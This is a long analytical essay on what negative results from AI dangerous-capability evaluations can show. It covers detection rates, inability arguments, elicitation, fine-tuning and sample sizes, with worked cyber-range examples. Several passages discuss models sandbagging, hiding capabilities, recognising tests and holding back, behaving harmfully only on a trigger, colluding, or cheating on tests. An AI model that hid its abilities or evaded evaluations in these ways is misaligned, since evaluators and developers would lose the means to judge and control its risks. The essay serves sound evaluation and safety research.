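A negative result can come about because the model has the capability and the evaluation misses it, which has probability π(1−s). It can also come about because the model lacks the capability and the evaluation raises no false alarm, which has probability (1−π)(1−f). The probability that the model has the capability after a negative result is the missed cases as a share of all the negative ones:

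P(capable | negative) = π(1−s) / [π(1−s) + (1−π)(1−f)]

Suppose we evaluate 1,000 models, with π = 0.2 and f = 0.05. Then 200 models have the capability and 800 lack it, and 760 of those 800 get a negative result. If s = 0.9, the evaluation misses 20 capable models, so 20 of the 780 negative results are wrong, or 2.6%. If s = 0.5, it misses 100, so 100 of the 860 negative results are wrong, or 11.6%.

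If s = 0.05, the evaluation comes out positive on 5% of capable models and 5% of the others, so it doesn't distinguish between them. Of the 950 negative results, 190 come from capable models. That is 20%, the same as the probability before the test, so a negative result is no evidence about whether a model has the capability.

The probability that remains also depends heavily on the starting point. The table keeps f at 0.05.

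| Probability before the evaluation | After a negative result, s = 0.9 | s = 0.5 | s = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6% | 2.7% | 5% |
| 20% | 2.6% | 11.6% | 20% |
| 50% | 9.5% | 34.5% | 50% |

Equivalently, a negative result multiplies the odds of the capability by (1−s)/(1−f), so it lowers them only if s is greater than f. With f = 0.05 and s = 0.9, it divides the odds by about 9.5, however skillfully the result is interpreted. With the same f, lowering the probability from 20% to 1% would require a detection rate of about 96%.

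Using the wrong s can badly distort the estimated probability that a model has the capability. In the example of the hundred capable models, a developer who applied the overall rate of 0.9 would report a remaining probability of 2.6%. For models that give up early, s is 0, and if their false-alarm rate is also 5%, the correct figure is 20.8%. A negative result for these models makes the capability very slightly more likely, because a few incapable models test positive and no capable ones do.

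Mayo would object to π. In *An Error-Statistical Philosophy of Evidence*, she argues that people can't settle scientific disagreements by consulting their own degrees of belief, since those beliefs will reflect the same disagreements. Her account uses only probabilities that describe how the test behaves. *Severe Testing* (Mayo, 2019) distinguishes the goal of finding well-tested claims from the goal of finding highly probable ones, and attributes much of the disagreement among experts about statistical reform to this difference.

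The objection is strong for a new AI model. The 20% is somebody's opinion, because the model wasn't drawn at random from a population in which 20% of models are dangerous. A developer could follow Mayo and report only how likely the evaluation was to detect the capability if the model had it. But whoever decides on the release still needs some idea of how likely the capability is, because a 10% chance of a miss matters much more if the model probably has the capability than if it almost certainly lacks it. It seems best for developers to report s, with the evidence for it, and let readers put in their own π.

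### Tests that never miss

Counterfactual sensitivity alone is easy to achieve. An evaluation that comes out positive on every model would come out positive if the model being tested had the capability. Its detection rate is 100%, but so is its false-alarm rate, and it can never give the negative result a developer would need.

Nozick found a similar gap in his own condition. He imagines a person floating in a tank while psychologists stimulate his brain to make him believe he is floating in a tank. The belief is true, and he wouldn't have it if he weren't in the tank. But he doesn't know that he is in the tank, because the psychologists could just as well have given him the opposite belief.

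Nozick therefore adds a condition, which philosophers call adherence, that if p were true, S would believe it. For an evaluation, this means that the result would be negative if the model lacked the capability, so the evaluation that is always positive fails the condition. Mayo's current wording, in *Error Statistics versus Bayes Factor Tests* (2025), includes a similar safeguard. It requires a test that probably would have found evidence against a claim "just if" the claim is false.

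False alarms do harm mainly through how developers respond to them. Their direct effect in the formula is small. With π = 0.2 and s = 0.9, raising f from 5% to 50% only raises the remaining probability from 2.6% to 4.8%. But a developer whose evaluation keeps flagging harmless models will be tempted to raise the threshold or ignore the positives, and either will cause the developer to miss more of the dangerous ones.

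### Objections to the sensitivity condition

Nozick's condition has had many critics, and some of their objections carry over to evaluations.

In *Philosophical Explanations*, Nozick describes a grandmother who sees that her grandson is well when he visits. If he were ill, the family would keep him away and tell her he was fine, so she would believe he was well in either case. She still seems to know that he is well. Nozick therefore holds fixed the method by which she forms her belief, and asks whether she would believe he was well if he were ill and she looked at him.

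This is why the condition for evaluations mentions "this evaluation". If a model had a dangerous capability, its developer might have noticed something odd during training and ordered different tests. But that wouldn't make the tests it actually ran any better at detecting the capability.

When asking whether an evaluation would have detected a capability in a more capable model, we should hold the procedure fixed, including how experts follow up leads, but not the exact prompts. In expert red teaming, specialists choose each prompt based on the model's last answer. A more capable model would have given more promising answers, and the specialists would have pursued them. It would therefore be unfair to judge the evaluation by the exact prompts that the weaker model happened to receive.

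Ernest Sosa raised a deeper objection in 1999. In his example, someone in a tall building drops a bag of rubbish down the chute and believes it will soon be in the basement. If the bag had snagged, this person would still believe that. The belief isn't sensitive, but most people would call it knowledge, because bags almost never snag.

Sosa proposed replacing sensitivity with a condition called safety, which requires roughly that the person would not believe p unless p were true. For an evaluation, safety requires that the result would not have been negative unless the model lacked the capability. An evaluation can meet one condition without meeting the other, although safety sounds like sensitivity turned round. Sensitivity depends on the nearest situation in which the model is capable, however far-fetched, whereas safety ignores that situation if it could not easily have happened.

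Some claims that a model lacks a capability rest on safety alone. Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024) mention in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* that anyone who knows how OpenAI's early language model GPT-2 was built can conclude that it can't process audio. This conclusion doesn't depend on an evaluation, so a bad evaluation wouldn't undermine it.

But that is also why safety is the wrong condition for judging an evaluation. Suppose a test for audio processing were broken and always came out negative. Its result for GPT-2 would be safe, because GPT-2 could not easily have had the ability, but it would provide no evidence, because π was already tiny and would stay the same. Developers of the most advanced models run evaluations because they can't already dismiss the capability as remote, so they need a test that can change their estimate. Sosa may well be right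 about knowledge, but a developer that cites a negative result still needs the test to be sensitive.

A further objection is that, on Nozick's account, a person can know something without knowing what obviously follows from it. Suppose that if this model could hack, it would do so openly and the evaluation would detect it. An evaluator can then know from a negative result that the model can't hack. It obviously follows that the model isn't a skilled hacker hiding its skill. But the evaluation isn't sensitive to that, since a model hiding its skill would have produced the same negative result, so the evaluator doesn't know it. Many philosophers find this absurd because they accept closure, the principle that people know whatever they correctly infer from what they know.

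Defenders of sensitivity have replied by applying the condition to reasons instead of beliefs. *Knowledge as Fact-Tracking True Belief* requires that a person's reasons for a belief wouldn't hold if the belief weren't true, and claims that this preserves closure. This version suits evaluations well, because a negative result is a reason to believe that the model lacks the capability.

With or without closure, the evaluator needs a reason beyond the negative result to discount concealment. If closure holds, the evaluator can't know that the model lacks a skill without knowing that it isn't hiding the skill. If closure fails, the evaluator can set concealment aside as long as the nearest capable version of the model wouldn't conceal anything.

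### From a negative result to a claim of absence

Developers who cite negative results are arguing that a system can't perform certain tasks even if nobody tries to stop it. Balesni and colleagues, most of them at the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, call this an inability argument. They discuss it as part of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause serious harm in a particular setting. In 2024 they observed that developers were relying primarily on inability arguments.

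Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, list assumptions that inability arguments need, and Balesni and colleagues give an overlapping list. With two practical additions, the argument runs as follows:

1. A model with the dangerous capability could do the proxy tasks.
2. With the elicitation that the evaluators used, it would have succeeded at those tasks at some minimum rate.
3. At that rate, it would have succeeded often enough in the trials they ran to reach the threshold.
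4. The scorer would have counted those successes.
5. The evaluation came out negative.

Therefore the model lacks the dangerous capability.

According to Barnett and Thiergart, success at a proxy task must be necessary for success at the dangerous task. If the evaluators overlook a route to the harm, a model could fail every proxy task and still be dangerous. For instance, it might be bad at writing attack code but very good at talking an employee into handing over a password.

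Balesni and colleagues describe evaluators as drawing a graph of the abilities that contribute to a harm, choosing tasks for each one, estimating the probability that the model can do each task, and combining the estimates. The tasks must cover every ability in the graph, or failure on the existing tasks must strongly predict failure on the missing ones. The tasks must also be realistic enough to predict what the model would do in use.

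The argument doesn't require the proxy task to be strictly necessary for the dangerous capability, since a few capable models that failed it would lower s only a little. But it may not be enough for performance on the task to predict the capability. Borsboom notes that height and weight have a correlation of about 0.8, but nobody would accept a bathroom scale as a measure of height. If proxy performance and the dangerous capability have risen together only because developers improved both at once, the correlation could fail to hold in the next model.

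Balesni and colleagues ask evaluators to elicit performance close to the model's ceiling, or to have a way to extrapolate to it. If better scaffolding typically adds 20 points to a score within a year, evaluators could allow for that when they set the threshold. Evaluators also need some assurance against sandbagging. Balesni and colleagues suggest arguing that the model is unable to sandbag, monitoring it for signs that it intends to, or preventing it from doing so, for example by fine-tuning it on examples of good performance.

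The claim that a model can't sandbag is itself an inability claim, so it will usually rest on another negative result, obtained with its own proxy tasks and elicitation. Balesni and colleagues acknowledge that evaluators can't use this claim when testing for the abilities that sandbagging requires, because the argument would be circular.

Scoring and the number of trials also belong in the argument, because a scoring mistake or too few trials can give a capable model a negative result. Neither list has a separate entry for them, perhaps because they seem like routine matters that a competent evaluator will get right.

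If an evaluation can come out positive only by way of all four premises about a capable model, its detection rate s is the probability that they all hold for such a model. If each has a 90% chance of holding, given the ones before it, s is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. With a prior probability of π = 0.2 and a false-positive rate of f = 0.05, a negative result then leaves an 8.3% probability that the model has the capability, more than three times the 2.6% for a detection rate of 90%. If three of the premises were 99% certain and elicitation had only a 30% chance of being adequate, s would be about 29% and the remaining probability 15.7%. Extra work on the three strong premises would barely reduce that probability.

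All of this shows only that the model lacks one capability. To conclude that the model is safe, a developer must also claim that the evaluators have considered every capability that could cause serious harm. Barnett and Thiergart call this comprehensive threat modelling. They think developers might be able to defend this claim for misuse, if evaluators can find every method an attacker would find. The claim is much harder to defend for an AI system that acts on its own, because the system may notice methods that people don't. They draw the same contrast for proxy tasks and elicitation.

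Barnett and Thiergart propose that regulators require developers to publish these assumptions, justify each one, and have outside experts review them. If the justifications are inadequate, development should stop. This rule is demanding because they also say that nobody currently knows how to justify the assumption of full elicitation for systems that act on their own. A developer would have to find another reason to believe such a system is safe, or stop. The publication requirement is easier to accept, and it would at least make a developer explain why it assumes that a capable model would have tried.

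The premises must also all concern the same model. A modest model that can do the proxy tasks will generally do them when asked, and an evaluator who has seen this many times may feel sure about elicitation. But a model that could carry out the real attack would probably be much stronger, and it might recognise the test and hold back. "If it could do the attack, it could do the proxy" and "if it could do the proxy, it would" may therefore both be true while "if it could do the attack, it would do the proxy" is false, because the nearest model that can do the proxy may be unable to do the attack. Evidence about elicitation has to come from cases that resemble this model as it would be with the dangerous capability, including whatever else would be different about it.

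## Which nearby cases an evaluation should detect

An evaluator who asks whether a test would have detected a capability has to imagine a model that has it. Many models fit that description, including the tested model with a better prompt and a much larger model from a rival company. The same test could easily detect the capability in one of these and miss it in another.

The philosopher David Lewis, who published a leading theory of counterfactuals in 1973, held that we should judge a counterfactual by the possible situations where its "if" clause is true and everything else is as close as possible to the real world. The course handout *Counterfactuals* (2025) gives his example, "If kangaroos had no tails, they would topple over". This is true if kangaroos topple over in the closest situations where they lack tails, even if they would stay upright in a far-fetched situation where people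 had given them crutches.

It is harder to say what counts as close. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an objection about Richard Nixon. It seems true that if he had pressed the button, there would have been a nuclear holocaust, yet a world where the wiring fails and nobody dies is far more like ours than a devastated one. Lewis replied in 1979 by ranking which similarities matter most, and Kment's *Counterfactuals and Explanation* gives counterexamples to that ranking.

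Other theories start from which facts depend on which others. Suppose you decline to bet on heads and the coin lands heads. If you had bet, you would have won, because how the coin lands doesn't depend on whether you bet. Suppose instead that a man always wears his hat in the rain and otherwise wears it at random. It is raining and he has his hat on. We can't say he would be wearing it if it were dry, because the rain is why he has it on.

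When evaluators consider how a model would behave if it had the capability, they should hold fixed whatever doesn't depend on the capability, such as the tasks and the elicitation budget, and let the rest vary. For example, a model may attempt every task only because it is too weak to recognise a test, so evaluators shouldn't assume that a version with the capability would do the same.

### Why a capability doesn't change on its own

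A trained network has no separate setting for each capability, because training adjusts billions of parameters together and many of them affect several kinds of output. A developer who wanted to see how its model would behave if it could plan cyberattacks might train it on examples of attacks, but the model would probably also get better at programming and at long tasks in general. If every example fully answered a harmful request, the model would probably also refuse less and pick up the examples' style.

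Some of these changes make the capability easier to detect and others make it harder. A model that refuses less will show more of what it can do, but a model that understands computer systems well enough to attack one may also notice that a test network has no real users.

This causes trouble for applying a standard idea from the philosophy of causation. James Woodward and others explain causes by what would happen under an intervention, a change that affects the outcome only through the supposed cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* gives the example of a drug trial in which the drug is ineffective, but patients recover because of a placebo effect. Giving them the drug affects their recovery without acting through the drug's chemistry, which one of Woodward's conditions forbids. Another condition requires the intervention to leave the outcome's other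 causes unchanged.

Fine-tuning can easily break both conditions. If it teaches a model the answer format of a biology test along with some biology, the format alone may raise the score. Psychologists have a similar problem. Eronen (2018) argues in *Causal Discovery and the Problem of Psychological Interventions* that psychological interventions are likely to be "fat-handed", meaning that they change several things at once, and that there are no tools for drawing causal conclusions from them.

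We can know what an intervention would do even if it is physically impossible. Perhaps nothing could move the moon without also disturbing the tides in some other way, but we can still use Newton's theory to calculate how the tides would change if the moon's pull were different. Nobody has a comparable theory of neural networks for predicting how a model would behave with one extra capability.

The question may not have a single answer, because a model could gain the capability in different ways. It might become able to help with a weapon by memorising a protocol or by becoming a better scientist, and a test of novel problems might detect the capability only in the second case. The same problem arises with total cholesterol, which combines different kinds of cholesterol, so the effect of raising it on heart disease can depend on how it is raised. *Well defined interventions and causal variable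 choice* calls this manipulation ambiguous and notes that the ambiguity would remain even without confounding or random error.

An evaluator needs to know what result the test would give for a capable model that could actually exist, and such a model would differ from the tested one in other ways too. A capable counterpart is therefore a system like the one tested, except that it has the capability and whatever other differences the capability would require. Woodward's conditions isolate the effect of one cause, so evaluators don't really want an intervention that meets them perfectly.

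### Five capable counterparts

The table lists five kinds of capable counterpart. A checkpoint is a copy of a model that its developer saved during training.

| Capable counterpart | What stays the same | What else may change |
|---|---|---|
| The same weights with other prompts or tools | The whole network | The text it receives and the software around it |
| A later checkpoint or larger model from the same recipe | Most of the training data and methods | General skill, including skill at recognising tests |
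| The same model, fine-tuned to gain the capability | The architecture and most of what the model had learned | Refusals, style and familiarity with the test |
| A model that has the capability but hides it | Possibly the whole network | How well its test results reflect its ability |
| A capable model from another developer | Little except the capability | Data, architecture, training and refusals |

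If a model fails an evaluation and then does the task with the same weights and a better scaffold, as GPT-4 Turbo did, it already had the capability when it failed. Nobody has to imagine a different model. In Lewis's theory, no situation is closer to the real world than the real world is, so if a model has the capability, its negative result is enough to show that the evaluation lacks counterfactual sensitivity.

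The evaluation should therefore be positive in this case, but not every scaffolded system counts as the same model. Harding and Sharadin think that especially complex scaffolding creates a new model. If a scaffold passes all the hard steps to a stronger model, the system's success shows little about what the weaker model can do.

A positive result on a later checkpoint or a larger model in the same family shows that the tasks are possible and that at least one model with similar training displayed the capability when it had it. GPT-6.2 Astra may be an example, because it broke into the simulated company network that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed to break into, though outsiders don't know how much of their training the two models share.

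A sibling model that has the capability may be too strong to be a good test case. An evaluation that detects the capability in a model that succeeds every time may miss it in one that succeeds once in ten attempts. If the model being evaluated has the capability, it probably succeeds only occasionally. The earliest checkpoint with the capability would be a better test case if evaluators had a way to identify it other than the evaluation itself.

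Some evidence suggests that models in one family share more than their training recipe. Balasubramanian and colleagues compared a small model's activations before and after its later training, and used the difference to steer a larger model in the same family. The larger model's score on a set of mathematics problems rose from 61.1% to 71.3%, while the version of it that had gone through its own later training scored 67.8%.

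This makes it more plausible that siblings would do the dangerous task in similar ways. But the results across families are preliminary, and the researchers' general claim that capabilities correspond to directions which can be transferred between models is a hypothesis. The difference they extracted could also include other changes from the later training, such as style. Two models that share mathematical skill may still respond quite differently to a test of dangerous capabilities.

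Evaluators can also test a copy of the model fine-tuned to have the capability, which keeps more of the original than a different model would. If the copy tests positive, a network of this size and design can score high enough to be detected. That result doesn't show how often the evaluation would detect models that gain the capability in ordinary training, because fine-tuning may also have made the copy refuse less or taught it the format. To check, evaluators could fine-tune a second copy on harmless questions in the same format. If the second copy's score rises almost as much, the improvement mostly comes from learning the format.

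The model being tested may, with its current weights, be hiding the capability, so the evaluation should also be positive in that case. This is much harder, because a model that hides a capability fails in the same way as one that lacks it. Researchers have trained models to hide capabilities in order to test detection methods. Detecting the capability in one of these models shows that the evaluation can overcome that particular way of hiding it.

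A capable model from another developer is the most distant case, but it may be the easiest to get. If the evaluation is negative even on this model, the tasks, the elicitation or the scoring are probably faulty. A positive result makes such faults less likely but shows almost nothing about whether the model at hand would refuse, give up early or hold back.

An evaluation should ideally come out positive when run on any of the five. A negative result for the model at hand would be a mistake if that model already has the capability and is hiding it or needs a better prompt, but not just because a successor or a rival's model has it. If a fine-tuned copy has the capability, whether the negative result is a mistake depends on who could do the fine-tuning.

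### What people could do and what the model might do

The philosopher W. V. Quine pointed out that one person could say Caesar would have used the atom bomb if he had been in charge in Korea, while another could say he would have used catapults. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lewis took such examples to show that the speaker's purposes help determine which possibilities are relevant. Similarly, the purpose of an evaluation helps determine which nearby cases it should detect.

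*When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, distinguishes two purposes of capability elicitation. Human-bounding elicitation puts an upper limit on what an adversary could achieve by prompting, scaffolding or fine-tuning a model. Generalization-bounding elicitation puts an upper limit on what the model might do if something in real use "unlocks" dangerous behaviour that the test didn't.

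For both purposes, evaluators replace a person or model they don't trust with a stand-in that is at least as dangerous. A red team stands in for human adversaries. Redwood Research imagines one with 100 full-time contractors, who are probably more numerous and individually more skilled than the lone terrorists they represent. Evaluators can compare labour and skill without understanding much about how the model works internally. To stand in for the model itself, they need a version that behaves as badly as the deployed model could, for example if the deployed model has been sandbagging.

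An evaluation can be good for one purpose and poor for the other. A red team of excellent prompt writers may find everything a criminal could get from the model. It might still miss a capability that the model shows only when there are strong signs that it is in real use, because the team may not be able to reproduce those signs.

If evaluators want to know what attackers could do with a model, it doesn't matter whether fine-tuning brought out an existing skill or taught a new one, because an attacker who fine-tuned the model the same way would also end up with a model that has the skill. But if they want to know what the model itself might do, a skill taught by their fine-tuning is a false alarm, because the deployed model never had that training.

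### One model released in two ways

Suppose a model solves 4% of the tasks in a cyber evaluation with a 50% threshold. The evaluators then spend $500 fine-tuning a copy on 200 worked examples, and the copy solves 60%. This pair of results can support different conclusions.

In the first case, the developer releases the model with open weights, so anyone with the examples and $500 can download it and fine-tune it into the 60% model. The evaluation should come out positive. Without fine-tuning, it would miss a capability that attackers would gain from the release.

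How close this case is depends partly on how hard the fine-tuning examples are to obtain. The fine-tuned model is very close if attackers could collect them from public websites in an afternoon, but more remote if specialists needed months to write them, at least until somebody publishes a similar set.

Redwood Research thinks that a red team can stay competitive with lone terrorists as methods improve, because both can read the same published research. But it doubts that a developer could find a stand-in for "the entirety of the ML research community", whose work could make an open model much more dangerous over time. The developer can forecast these improvements before release and monitor them afterwards, but after release it can do little about the copies people already have, because it can't recall the weights.

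Suppose the developer keeps the weights on its own servers, and users can only send text through an interface that filters harmful requests and doesn't allow fine-tuning. Harding and Sharadin suggest that evaluators assessing what a model can do in a particular deployment should vary only what could vary in that deployment, which in this case is the prompt. If a strong red team tries a wide range of prompts and never gets above 4%, the negative result is probably right about what users could do. The developer can repeat the evaluation as prompting methods improve, and restrict access if the result changes.

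The 60% result still matters for the guarded model, because a thief who copied the weights could fine-tune them too.

If the 200 examples brought out a skill that was already in the weights, the evaluation that gave 4% missed it, and something in real use might also lead the model to use it. If the examples taught the skill, the 4% was accurate. The developer needs to know which of these happened if it offers the model through the guarded interface, but not if it releases the weights.

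### Revealing a capability or teaching it

Balasubramanian and colleagues call a capability latent if prompting or steering can bring it out, and absent if the model needs explicit training to acquire it. But this distinction doesn't settle whether the 200 examples brought out an existing skill or added a new one, because light training can do either. Evaluators can get useful but fallible evidence from how much data the training needed, how much that data overlapped with the test, and how far the improvement transferred to other tasks.

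The amount of data matters because, as Harding and Sharadin argued, success after very little fine-tuning suggests the model already had the ability. Two hundred short examples can't contain everything a person would need to know to break into computer networks, so the model must have learned much of it before fine-tuning. Changing a model's willingness should take even less data. Redwood Research argues that "do not sandbag" is a simple rule, like "do not refuse", and that removing refusals takes very few examples, though whether training reliably removes sandbagging is a separate question.

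A model that lacks only one piece of knowledge is the hard case for this criterion. If a model knows every step of making a weapon except one closely guarded detail, a single training example that supplies the detail would turn failure into success by teaching the model something new.

If evaluators train a model directly on the skill they are testing, they may simply teach it that skill. For example, a model could evade safety tests by behaving harmfully only in response to a trigger. Redwood Research thinks even GPT-2 could probably learn to do this when the trigger is the date 2024 in its prompt, but that would not show that GPT-2 had been hiding the skill. Evaluators can reduce this problem by keeping the training examples different from the test.

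If the training tasks overlap too little with the test tasks, training may not stop the model from holding back on the test. In another of Redwood Research's examples, a developer has ten dangerous tasks, trains the model on five of them at random and tests it on the other five. The model does badly on one of the test tasks, collusion, in which AI systems secretly work together. It may be unable to collude, or it may be holding back only on collusion, which training on the other tasks might not have changed. The developer could add collusion to the training set, but that would risk teaching the model to collude.

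Transfer seems the most informative criterion. If all 200 examples concern websites and the model also gets much better at attacking industrial control systems, it probably already had a lot of knowledge about those systems.

Training can also teach a general habit that helps with many tasks. Balasubramanian and colleagues more than doubled a model's mathematics score by steering it along a direction for step-by-step reasoning. Because the direction didn't supply answers to particular questions, one could reasonably say that it revealed mathematical ability. One could also say that it gave the model a way of working without which the model failed most of the questions. The researchers favour the view that steering amplifies dormant abilities, partly because the gains were greater when the model already represented those abilities more strongly. For a dangerous capability, evaluators should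 also ask whether users could supply the missing habit themselves, perhaps just by telling the model to reason step by step.

The GPT-2 example suggests that evaluators could also give the same fine-tuning to a model they are confident lacks the capability, such as a much smaller one from the same family. If that model improves just as much, the data probably taught the skill. If only the evaluated model improves, the data can't alone explain the improvement, but the model might have learned the skill quickly rather than already had it.

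Developers could also report how the score changes with the number of training examples, from none to several thousand. Readers could then find the score for the number of good examples they think attackers could collect, whether that is 50 or 5,000.

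## How weak a capability a test can detect

Even a well-designed evaluation can miss a capability by chance. A model that succeeds once in fifty attempts will probably fail the first ten, and evaluators who stop there will report a negative result. The number of attempts therefore heavily affects how weak a capability they can detect. The calculations below assume that the model tries every time and that the scorer recognises every success. The first assumption is needed because more attempts may not reveal the capability if the model fails on purpose.

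### What a run of failures rules out

Let p be the model's chance of success in a single attempt. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all n of them fail is (1 − p)^n. With p = 13.9% and n = 20, this comes to 5%. So if the model's success rate were 13.9% or higher, twenty attempts would all fail at most 5% of the time. After twenty failures, statisticians would say with 95% confidence that p is below 13.9%. To get the limit for any n, set (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solve for p:

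p < 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

*Target-Oriented Statistical Compression* (2026) gives the general formula, which allows any error rate in place of 0.05 and dates back to Clopper and Pearson (1934). When the error rate is 0.05 and n is large, the formula gives approximately 3/n.

The 95% means that the method sets the limit below the true rate at most 5% of the time. The probability that this model's rate is below the limit also depends on how likely the capability was before the test, so it may not be 95%.

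| Failures in a row | Success rates ruled out at 95% confidence | Chance of at least one success in 100 attempts at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45.1% and above | over 99.9% |
| 20 | 13.9% and above | over 99.9% |
| 59 | 5% and above | 99% |
| 100 | 3% and above | 95% |
| 299 | 1% and above | 63% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% and above | 10% |

The last column matters because attackers can often try again. If a model succeeds in 1% of attempts, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. An evaluator who makes 20 attempts has only an 18% chance of detecting the capability, even if a single success counts as a positive result.

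Evaluators also need far more attempts than the attacker they are worried about. To show with 95% confidence that an attacker has at most a 5% chance of succeeding even once in 100 attempts, evaluators would need 5,841 attempts without a success. A run on the simulated network that GPT-6.2 Astra broke into cost $168. At that price, 299 runs would cost about $50,000, and 5,841 runs would cost nearly $1 million.

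Kaur's 2026 preprint *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, from a security company's research lab, applies this arithmetic to eight public sets of safety tests. Most of them count harmful answers rather than successes at a dangerous task, but the calculation is the same. Seven of the eight have the 299 prompts needed to rule out a rate of 1%, but none has enough to rule out 0.1%. A model that gave harmful answers at a true rate of 0.1% would have a 59% chance of giving none on AdvBench's 520 prompts. Ruling out a rate of one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 prompts, and Kaur argues that at some point evaluators should look for other kinds of evidence instead of asking for bigger benchmarks.

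Kaur's calculations also qualify the idea that a success is stronger evidence than a failure. Suppose evaluators run 520 prompts to find out whether a model's rate of harmful answers is 1% or 0.5%. A single harmful answer would favour the lower rate by a factor of about 7, because a 1% rate should produce about five. No harmful answers would favour the lower rate by a factor of about 14.

### Testing for absence

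Most scientific studies assume that there is no effect and look for evidence against that assumption. A study that is too small will usually find none, and a careless reader may take this as evidence of no effect. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, reverse the starting assumption. Evaluators choose a success rate p₀ that would be dangerous, assume that the model's rate is at least that high, and conclude that it is lower only if the results would be very unlikely under that assumption.

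A model can't pass this test just because the evaluation was small, but it can pass despite an occasional success. To rule out a success rate of 1%, evaluators need 299 attempts if none succeeds and 473 if one does.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their methods to published data and found that several widely cited evaluations with negative results were too weak to support the thresholds that the accompanying policy claims implied. Developers' other evidence can have the same problem. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists sample size among several reasons to think that a survey about model use, cited in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, provided little evidence about the overall risk.

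Evaluators can save some attempts by checking the results as they arrive. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi do this with the sequential probability ratio test. They report that, for a model that lacks the capability, this test is as reliable as checking only at the end and needs up to 40% fewer attempts on average.

For example, suppose evaluators want to tell a dangerous success rate of 10% from a tolerable one of 1%, with a 5% chance of error either way. They keep a score that starts at 1. A failure is 1.1 times as likely at the tolerable rate (0.99/0.90), so each failure multiplies the score by 1.1. A success is ten times as likely at the dangerous rate, so each success divides the score by 10. They stop and call the rate tolerable if the score reaches 19, or dangerous if it falls to 1/19.

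The sequential test clears the model after 31 failures in a row, and each success cancels out about 24 failures. If the model's true success rate is 1%, the test needs about 40 attempts on average. A test with the same error rates but a fixed number of attempts needs 61.

A model with a rate of 4% falls between the two rates and could easily pass. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), a paper on automated driving, recommends setting both rates more conservatively than the acceptable limit, so that a substandard system rarely passes. If 4% is already too dangerous, evaluators should set the upper rate at 4% or less and accept a longer test.

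Testing for more capabilities raises the chance that at least one test wrongly clears the model. Suppose a model has ten dangerous capabilities, each exactly at its threshold, and each test has a 5% chance of wrongly clearing it. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one wrong clearance is 40%. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted chance of error by the number of tests, which leaves 0.5% for each. Ruling out a success rate of 1% then takes 528 failures in a row instead of 299. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also give a version of the Simes correction, which is less strict and takes all the results into account.

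*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), a framework for studying how much AI helps people do harm, warns that strict corrections such as Bonferroni can hide real risks. That is right for such studies, which usually start by assuming that AI doesn't help, so a correction makes it harder to report a danger. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi's seemingly opposite recommendation is also right for their test, because a correction makes it harder to dismiss the danger they assume is there.

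### A network attack that succeeded three times in ten

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones, in which a complete attack takes 32 steps. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

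If the model's true success rate was 30%, an evaluator who made only three attempts would have had a 34% chance of seeing them all fail and reporting that no model could complete the attack. With ten attempts, the chance would have been 3%. But ten attempts don't measure the rate precisely, since three of them succeeding is compatible with any rate from about 7% to 65%. If the true rate was near 7%, all ten attempts would have failed about half the time.

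AISI tested some earlier models even less. It gave Claude Opus 4.5 only five runs with the full budget of 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text a model processes). None finished the attack, but five failures rule out only success rates of 45% and above.

AISI also counted how many steps each model completed. Mythos Preview averaged 22 of the 32, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the steps as forming nine milestones, including stealing credentials and moving from one machine to another.

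Suppose, as a simplification, that a model has a 90% chance of completing each step and stops at its first failure. It would finish all 32 steps only 3% of the time, so ten runs would probably show no successes. But it would complete nearly nine steps on average, so evaluators could easily tell it from a model that completed none. If its chance on each step rose to 96%, it would finish 27% of the time and average between 17 and 18 steps. A small improvement on each step can therefore greatly raise the chance of a complete attack, and evaluators can get some warning of this from the step count.

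Step counts can also mislead if a model gets stuck early. Mythos Preview failed to complete a second network, Cooling Tower, which was designed to test attacks on industrial equipment. AISI cautioned that the failure didn't necessarily mean the model was bad at such attacks, because it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network. An attacker who already had access to the industrial part wouldn't have needed the steps that stopped the model.

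The following month, AISI reported that a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview had completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10. The rise from three to six on The Last Ones is weak evidence of improvement by itself. If the two checkpoints were equally good and had nine successes between them, the newer one would get at least six of them about 18% of the time.

### Estimates based on the highest level detected

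Evaluators often describe an AI system by the most dangerous thing they have seen it do. In *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) model this practice mathematically. They place dangers on a single scale of severity and estimate how dangerous a system is by the highest level that any test detects. They assume that tests above the system's true level always come out negative, so the estimate can never be too high, and missed detections bias it downwards.

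The size of the error depends on how thoroughly evaluators test each part of the scale. If k is a constant rate of detection per level, the estimate ends up too low by about 1/k levels on average. With k = 0.5, that is two levels. The chance of failing to notice that a system has passed a danger threshold by d levels is

P(miss) = e^(−kd)

With the same k, evaluators would have an 8% chance of failing to notice a system five levels past the threshold.

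This assumes that testing is equally thorough at every level, which is unlikely because evaluators have less experience with the most dangerous capabilities. In one of Bova and colleagues' scenarios, the threshold is at level 5 and the detection rate falls to 0.1 above level 6. By the time the system reaches level 10, the chance that testing has missed the crossing is about 40%, compared with just under 10% if testing had stayed equally thorough. More runs at level 5 would do little to detect abilities at level 9. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing effort between tests near the level of the best current systems and tests for more severe dangers.

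The numbers are only illustrations, and the paper acknowledges that real detection rates are hard to estimate. The assumption of no false alarms is also too optimistic, because a model that cheats on a hard test can make the estimate too high.

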